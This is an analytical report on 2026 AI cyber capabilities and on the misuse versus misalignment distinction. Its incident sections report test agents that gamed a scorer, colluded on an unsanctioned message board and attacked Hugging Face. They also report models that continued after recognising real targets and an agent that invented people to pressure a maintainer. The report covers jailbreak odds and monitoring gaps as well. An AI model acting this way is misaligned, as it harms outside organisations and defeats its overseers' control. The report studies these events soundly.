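AISI spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has several layers of protection, and the designers didn't plant a way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research section without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

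Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, all 12 runs would have cost about $2,000. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability, because a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below about 78%. No biology trial has come close to that precision, even with 153 people working for eight weeks.

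Although the results were precise, the test was unrealistic. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. It had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies rely on. A configuration mistake by AISI also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

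The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or better supporting software could improve it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which supports his view.

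AISI didn't test a comparison group of people without the models, so it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That matters less here than in biology, where a student with a model's help still has to do the laboratory work. If a model can carry out an entire attack after someone gives it a goal, a beginner with access to that model can too, and a beginner alone would almost certainly fail against a hardened network.

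### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working ways to exploit them, without human help.
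- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which was built for programming. As with biology the year before, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that the company also began piloting "trusted access" for cyber work, so what users could do with the model now depended partly on who they were.

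Six months later, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold, this time citing direct evidence. On a test of 20 serious flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. It also took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

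These results are impressive, but they cover one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI didn't say how many. A model can also be "Critical" without being able to break into every system. When the security firm Irregular tested the next version of Astra, the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

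OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version that refuses dangerous cyber requests, and software checks for abuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

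In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Attempts aren't really independent, and refusal is only one layer of protection. OpenAI also monitors conversations and refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, so someone who tries ten jailbreaks may be blocked from trying more. The calculation mostly shows why OpenAI needs these other layers.

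In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work that costs developers a quarter as much. It rated both "Critical". In a newer test of browser flaws, Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, nearly as often as GPT-6.2 Astra (53.5%) and far more often than the original GPT-6 Astra (31.5%). OpenAI's cheaper model had this capability less than three months after the company introduced it with great caution in its flagship.

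Both were available to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, so their safety depended heavily on the safeguards. Early tests showed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI responded by making them refuse more requests. It acknowledged that they were less useful than their predecessor even for permitted security work. The same month, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorized research into software flaws. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, the model was trained to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to test.

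### Can a cyberattack be as bad as a pandemic?

The damage from past cyberattacks has been mostly financial. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. That is ten times the dollar threshold in California's SB 53, but a tenth of the losses that Saeri and colleagues gave as an example of catastrophe in their survey of experts. No one has linked NotPetya to mass deaths. The survey doesn't show how cyberattacks alone compare with pandemics, because it grouped cyberattacks with weapons.

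One reason to expect less harm from cyberattacks than from biological attacks is that people can recover from them. A company can disconnect an infected computer, wipe it and restore its files from a backup, and a software maker can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but nobody can do this for people infected with a new virus. Most hackers also don't want a catastrophe, because criminals need victims who can pay and spies prefer to go unnoticed. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but says it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

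The opposing argument is about simultaneous attacks. Computers control electricity, water and hospitals, and thousands of organizations use the same software, so a single unknown flaw can expose all of them. In the past, shutting down fifty power companies on the same day would have required many skilled people. A model that works by itself could make this much cheaper. Repairs are also slow if the people making them have no electricity. A government at war might want this kind of damage, even though criminals don't. In its annual report, the NCSC considers repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure likely within two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

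How worrying this is depends mainly on whether an attacker with access to a network can do lasting physical damage. Cooling Tower is the closest test of this so far, but it has no defenders, and completing it doesn't show that a model could keep a real power station offline for a month.

Skeptics point out that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it restricted access and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests, yet its release didn't cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes this objection in its review of the evidence on Mythos. The objection is fair against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and serious attackers may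 take months to learn to use a new tool.

So far, cyber attack is the better documented of the two dangers, and it already does harm. It is probably also more likely to do serious damage in the next few years, but biology should still come first for anyone who ranks risks by how many people they could kill in the worst case.

### Who benefits from a head start?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders early access to their strongest cyber models, hoping they would find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. Defenders have some advantages, since they know their own systems and can search them openly. A repair to widely used software can also protect everyone who installs it.

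There is some evidence that this works on a small scale. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search for flaws in a test version of its own research platform. Its teams fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But flaws have to be fixed as well as found, and AISI had its own engineers and security experts on hand to do that.

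The head start may also be short. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. Haigh put it at 4 to 6 months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Once such a model can be downloaded, vetting users no longer helps much, because an attacker can remove its refusals and run it privately.

Suppose that defenders repair half of their remaining flaws every h months, and that attackers catch up after L months. The share of flaws still open when they do is

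2^(−L/h).

After a five-month head start, an organization that halves its flaws every month has about 3% of them left, while one that takes a year to halve them still has 75%. Early access therefore helps a large software company much more than a small hospital that struggles to install the updates it already has.

The attacks of late 2026 fit this pattern. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software meant for testing a company's own defenses, and ran it on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited no new flaws. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they looked for systems exposed to the internet and guessed weak passwords,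 and within minutes found weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

Restricting Astra does little to stop attacks like these, because much weaker models can carry them out. A program that helps experts find unknown flaws also does little, because these attacks exploit weaknesses that the organizations could have fixed years ago. Restricting the best models still makes sense for the more sophisticated attacks that only those models can carry out. It also gives people more time to prepare, but how useful that time is depends on people outside the AI companies.

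Haigh advised repairing flaws within hours instead of days, and replacing or disconnecting any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, repair or monitor. Following this advice will be slow and expensive for many hospitals and power companies, because they run equipment that was never meant to be online and that they can't easily replace.

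## Can misuse and misalignment still be told apart?

A model that can take over a company network by itself could do so on a criminal's orders or without orders from anyone. Some AI safety researchers questioned the distinction between misuse and misalignment years before such models existed.

### Neither villains nor freak accidents

Krueger (2023) attacked an older version of the division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He thought neither word described how a catastrophe would probably happen. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses the people who built and released the system. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the catastrophe, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

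Krueger expected negligence instead. Most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Suppose releasing a model is worth B to its developer, but has a probability p of causing a disaster that does harm L to each of N people, including the developer. The total expected harm is pNL, but the developer bears only pL of it. A selfish developer will therefore release the model whenever B is greater than pL, even if B is far smaller than pNL. Companies pollute for the same reason, and Krueger compared most existential risk from AI to climate change.

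Several people who replied to Krueger defended the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, where the risk is often painfully obvious but nobody has dealt with it. Rohin Shah, later a lead author of the DeepMind paper on the four risk areas, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse a company, because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that people who blame a careless developer will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

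Steven Byrnes raised a more practical problem. He wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He wrote that newcomers kept assuming he meant the second, however often he corrected them. Rob Bensinger also based the distinction on what the developers intended, so he counted a would-be dictator losing control of his AI as an accident.

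Byrnes also described a case that fits neither category, in which two countries each tell an AI to win a war and the two systems together kill everyone. He agreed with Krueger that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover everything, and Krueger clarified that he objected to treating them as the only two options, not to the words themselves. Krueger was right, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had been in 2019. This is a reason to add structural risk to the list and to ask who was negligent, but it doesn't justify merging misuse with misalignment.

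### Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a short talk that drew on Ngo's research at OpenAI, proposed merging the categories of misuse and misalignment. Ngo called the talk a provocation. He began with AI's change from tools to agents. Someone who misuses an agent gives it a goal and leaves it to work alone. From then on, the attack looks much like one by a misaligned agent that chose the goal itself. The two differ only in the first step, and Ngo doubted that this difference should determine how people classify threats.

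He then argued that technical work on the two problems overlaps. Developers monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment, and can use much of the same infrastructure for both. A deceptively aligned model may suddenly turn harmful, and so may a model with a backdoor, meaning that someone has secretly trained it to misbehave when it receives a particular input. A message from one AI that makes another do something bad poses much the same problem for the developer as a jailbreak written by a person.

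Ngo argued that misuse and misalignment each cover cases too different from one another to be useful categories for governance. A government worried about terrorists with biological weapons may want to restrict open-weight models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state with such a program will have AI whatever the rules on open models. If states are the main worry, open models might be desirable because defenders could use them. Misalignment varies just as much, since a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

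Ngo suggested the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He thought that in most cases nobody would need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge. People could instead sort coalitions by size, from terrorist groups to large institutions. He hoped this would keep AI safety from splitting into one camp that fears AI in too many hands and another that fears it in too few.

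Ngo's point about monitoring is persuasive. A program that watches an agent break into a server can stop it without knowing who chose the target. But the first step matters more than he allowed, because it is where a company can refuse a request or turn away a customer, and where the police can arrest someone. His governance examples show that "misuse" is too broad to settle a policy by itself, which supports using finer categories. The new term also leaves out harm unrelated to grabbing power, such as when an agent shuts down a hospital's computers to close its fault reports.

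### Obedience helps criminals too

Dropping the distinction would also make it harder to describe a conflict between the two kinds of safety work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what some person or group wants, and they could use it to dominate everyone else. Large-scale misuse also seems to require a fair degree of alignment, since people can hardly misuse a system they can't steer.

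They conclude that this is a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma. Alignment comes in degrees, and it matters whom the system is aligned with. If an AGI served the interests of everyone who matters morally, nobody would be left out and suffer as a result. In practice, though, someone else could retrain it to serve narrower interests.

A simple calculation shows what the trade-off does and doesn't imply. Let a be the probability that an AGI is aligned, t the probability of catastrophe if it is misaligned, and m the probability of catastrophe through misuse if it is aligned. Then

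P(catastrophe) = (1 − a)t + am.

Suppose that t is 50% and m is 10%. If alignment research raises a from 50% to 90%, the total risk falls from 30% to 14%, although the part from misuse rises from 5% to 9%. Alignment research is still well worth doing on these numbers, but misuse makes up most of the remaining risk. If m were greater than t, the same research would increase the total risk.

How large m is depends partly on the methods that developers use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare several:

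| Approach | Likely effect on misuse risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback: training a model on ratings of its answers | Raises it | A more helpful and honest model is also more useful to attackers |
| Representation engineering: changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity | Raises it | Anyone with enough access can push the model toward harmful goals |
| Corrigibility: making a model let people correct it | Raises it | People who can correct its goals can also replace them with harmful ones |
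| Robustness: keeping a model's behavior stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | No direct increase | It could block jailbreaks, and it doesn't aim to give the model new goals |
| Governance: outside risk assessments, liability rules, less racing between developers | Lowers it, along with takeover risk | These measures don't make models more obedient |

They admit that these judgments are speculative and cover only a few methods. Still, the Anthropic researchers who developed "constitutional AI", a form of learning from feedback, had acknowledged that it would make harmful systems easier to train.

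Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that training models to refuse harmful requests reduces misuse, but they don't think it removes the trade-off. Developers train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time, and many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between those aims. Refusals are also easy to train away, and they offer little protection from the developers, who know how to change the model and might be working for a dictator or under threat from one.

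An AGI that firmly opposed misuse could probably resist most attempts, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But one that resists every attempt to give it harmful goals may also resist its developers when they try to fix a mistake in its goals. If it instead accepts every correction, it may also accept harmful goals from people who want to misuse it. This is the hardest part of the trade-off, and better refusal training doesn't solve it. A partly aligned system may combine misuse and misalignment if it follows instructions well enough to be useful to criminals but doesn't refuse reliably enough to stop them.

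### 700 agents and a test score

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. During the test, the models attacked a real company without any hostile hacker being involved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the version of the report published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose researcher took part in the investigation, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model not meant for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters switched off for the test.

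Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the flaw named in the task. But many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

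The agents' written reasoning shows that many had already worked out the hidden data but expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

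Early accounts made the behavior sound more innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, the investigators found that agents had recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can be interested only in a test score and still recognize that it is trespassing. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part.

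OpenAI attributed the incident to four kinds of misaligned behavior: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It traced some of this behavior to training. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training had reinforced this. OpenAI also thought the unauthorized communication came from training agents to work together.

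People also made mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know the message board existed, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

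Outsiders can't yet say how much the training was to blame. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI set the period that the investigators studied and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that any removals important to the conclusions were noted in the report. The researchers couldn't run the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. In Redwood Research's version of the report, they concede that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find root causes.

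### What Anthropic and the British institute found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed the access.

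In these cases the setup was mainly at fault. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments, the models did have access. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. A model that came across a real company therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise. Neither company checked the connections carefully enough beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened.

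The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the belief that everything was simulated. One of its arguments was that the computers gave the year as 2026. The harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems.
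- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence that a model had pursued a goal of its own. That fairly describes how the models got onto the internet, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognized the truth. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming a connection, which it can fix in a day, rather than its models' conduct. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warned that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

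AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, in the British institute's case, the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their best. In late July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are only a rough guide, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

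In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

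AISI blamed both itself and the models. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because models with alignment training hadn't previously seemed to need that instruction. It also had no monitoring designed for the test, and it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. That makes AISI's case better evidence of a problem with the models than most of Anthropic's cases. AISI still couldn't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

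The agents' actions are much better established than their reasons for acting. All three organizations rely heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what the agents believed, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung caution that nobody knows how accurately such text reflects what happens inside a model.

### Why the distinction is still useful

None of these cases was misuse, because no person intended the harm. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lack of malicious intent doesn't settle whether OpenAI was negligent or should pay for the damage. Krueger's objection has held up well here, because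 an investigator has to ask both what people intended and what they should have prevented.

The incidents confirmed that a model's hacking skill is dangerous whether or not a criminal is using the model, but misuse and misalignment still require different defenses.

Limits on users, such as vetting customers and banning suspicious accounts, do not control a model's own conduct. They would not have helped in July, when the people running the tests were authorized staff who intended no harm. Safeguards that examine what a model does can help. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, and Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Ngo was right that one set of monitors can guard against both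 misuse and misalignment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had built or used many of these protections with customers in mind and left them off in their own tests.

A model's good behavior is little protection once somebody else has stolen or downloaded its weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that such a person is effectively in the developer's position and can use the same alignment methods to make the model serve new goals. Only keeping the weights secure, or not publishing them, protects against this. They add that even intelligence agencies and the largest technology companies have suffered severe security breaches.

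Some remedies for misalignment also fail to reduce misuse. After July, OpenAI began training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents and to stay within the permissions they have been given. A model trained this way should ignore a stranger on a message board who tells it to attack a company, but it may be just as likely as before to comply if the order comes from its authorized operator.

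## Did the attention to misuse crowd out work on misalignment?

OpenAI began training its models to stay within their permissions only after some of them had attacked another company. By then it had been testing for almost four years whether models could help with weapons. This order of events makes it look as if work on misuse crowded out work on misalignment, meaning that misalignment got less money, staff or attention because misuse got more.

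People who complain that misuse crowded out work on misalignment may mean that it took away money and staff, researchers' attention, or policymakers' attention. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a government could talk only about terrorists and still pay for alignment research.

### What a fair comparison needs

Total spending on AI safety has grown, so a fall in misalignment's share would be weak evidence that attention to misuse crowded out work on misalignment. Suppose a funder spends $80 million on misalignment and $20 million on misuse, and five years later spends $150 million on each. Misalignment's share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but its budget has almost doubled.

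Whether misuse crowded it out depends on what the funder would have done otherwise. If a fraction d of the extra money for misuse would have gone to misalignment, then

loss to misalignment = d × increase in misuse spending.

The increase in this example is $130 million. If d is a quarter, work on misalignment received $32.5 million less than it otherwise would have, even though its budget grew. If the extra money came from a biodefense program that would never have funded alignment research, d is zero. It could even be negative if donors who came to fund work on misuse later funded work on misalignment too.

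Nobody can observe d, but some kinds of evidence would say more about it than others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse took money and staff | A funder or company moves a budget or a team from misalignment to misuse | What misalignment would have received without the misuse work |
| Misuse took researchers' attention | People who worked on misalignment, or were about to, choose misuse instead | People with the same skills who were free to choose |
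| Misuse took attention in policy | Officials drop a plan about misalignment and adopt one about misuse | What the same officials were planning before |

### What the grants show

No public data break down AI safety spending, staff or research papers by year into work on misuse and work on misalignment. People can count only a handful of grant programs, and even these are hard to classify as one or the other.

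In February 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical work in 21 areas, one of which combined jailbreaks with unintentional misalignment. A jailbreak is usually an attempt at misuse, but Open Philanthropy was interested in both problems as ways a model's training can fail. Funding for that area therefore can't be classified as only misuse work or only misalignment work.

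The British institute's grants are easier to classify, because its larger grant program is devoted to misalignment. In July 2025, five months after the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The project had £15 million and offered up to £1 million per grant. By February 2026 it had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen about 60 projects. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund, which covered misuse as well as human oversight, had £5 million. Some of the £27 million came from outside the government, and grants are only part of the institute's budget, since its own staff do most of its testing. Still, the size of the Alignment Project makes it unlikely that the institute was abandoning misalignment.

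Some evidence on the other side is that the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. It could have spent that money on alignment research, but there is no public sign that it planned to.

At least one person who works on these problems thinks that attention to misalignment crowded out work on misuse instead. In a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, the writer argued that too many specialists in global catastrophes had moved into AI alignment and too few worked on biological threats. The writer thought that AI offered more status and better careers, and that biosecurity had a plan and available funding but lacked people able to run large projects. This is one person's impression, and someone who replied suggested a different cause, that secrecy about biological dangers had made it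 hard to recruit anyone. Still, the post is a reason not to assume that people and money could only have moved from misalignment to misuse.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The clearest loss of staff was at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In October OpenAI set up a second team, Preparedness, to test for dangers such as weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

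Seven months after a team that mostly tested for misuse started, the misalignment team no longer existed. The people who left gave reasons other than being replaced by the new team.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought alignment deserved more effort, and so did preparedness and adversarial robustness (making models hold up against hostile users). If work on misuse had taken his team's resources, it would be odd for him to ask for more of it. William Saunders, who had left the team in February, also blamed the rush to release products, and compared OpenAI to the builders of the Titanic. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

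Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk each year, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total after two years.

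One of the few published staff counts also comes from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI at the company and that about 16 remained. He blamed the company's growing focus on products and people giving up one by one. His count is an estimate by a critic who had already left, and it doesn't show where the others went. Some alignment work continued elsewhere, since Leike kept working on it after joining Anthropic.

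### Who says that misalignment lost out?

Few people have argued in print that work on catastrophic misuse displaced work on misalignment. Leike says that products displaced it. Yudkowsky began writing "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought other people had taken over the term "AI safety" for lesser problems. His complaint about attention has some force, because a company can point to a large safety department even if hardly anyone in it works on the problem he cares about. But he objected at least as much to work on offensive chatbots as to work on biological weapons.

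The best argument that attention to misuse crowded out work on misalignment comes from people who never said it had. In 2023, safety researchers debated on an online forum whether they should work on adversarial robustness. The original poster thought they should, because a model that anyone can jailbreak could help someone cause a catastrophe. One reader doubted that preventing misuse by a company's customers was the best choice for many people who wanted to do good.

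The reader argued that large-scale hacking or persuasion would take a huge number of requests to a model, so society would probably notice before the damage became extreme, and governments could then restrict access. The reader also thought AI might not greatly raise the chance of a biological attack that killed more than 100 million people, because an attacker would still have to do the physical work and developers could leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but admitted that many people who knew more about biology disagreed. Finally, the reader thought that serious misuse would threaten an AI company's business.

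That last point matters most for crowding out, because if companies will pay to prevent misuse anyway, a researcher who chooses misuse adds less than one who chooses a problem no company is funding. A field can double its budget in a year, but training someone to do original alignment research takes much longer, so misuse could draw researchers away from misalignment even while funding for both grew.

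The post's author replied that robustness didn't have to be the best choice for any one person. He expected the field to grow from small groups to perhaps 10,000 people, who couldn't all work on the few topics then popular. Two he named were mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (the search for ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors). Both mainly address misalignment. He thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work, and the skeptic agreed with almost all of this.

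In 2023, even an advocate of work on misuse was asking for at most a tenth of researchers' time. This suggests that misuse had not yet displaced work on misalignment, but the evidence covers only one community, and AI companies hired many more people to work on safeguards afterward.

The argument about commercial sponsors has held up fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI built expensive filters against misuse without waiting for a law to require them. The argument that society would notice hacking early has held up less well, since two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic contacted them.

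### Where 272 experts put the two dangers

Extra attention to misuse might be reasonable if most experts thought it was a far greater danger than misalignment. The best recent check on expert opinion is the 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues, which asked about both. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and revise them over repeated rounds.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would add no new precautions against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of catastrophe by 2030:

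| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" is hard to classify because it mixes misuse with misalignment. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harms that require a person to use AI as a weapon. If the experts were thinking of a model that breaks into networks by itself, part of that 21.5% belongs to misalignment.

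Misalignment was in neither of the survey's top fives, for average severity or for the experts' greatest concerns. But the severity ranking hides how high its chance of catastrophe was. False information made the top five with a chance of only 12.8%. This is possible because the ranking uses the average level of harm, on a scale from 1 to 5. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm (level 3) scores 3.0. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and otherwise only "minor" harm (level 2) scores

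0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6.

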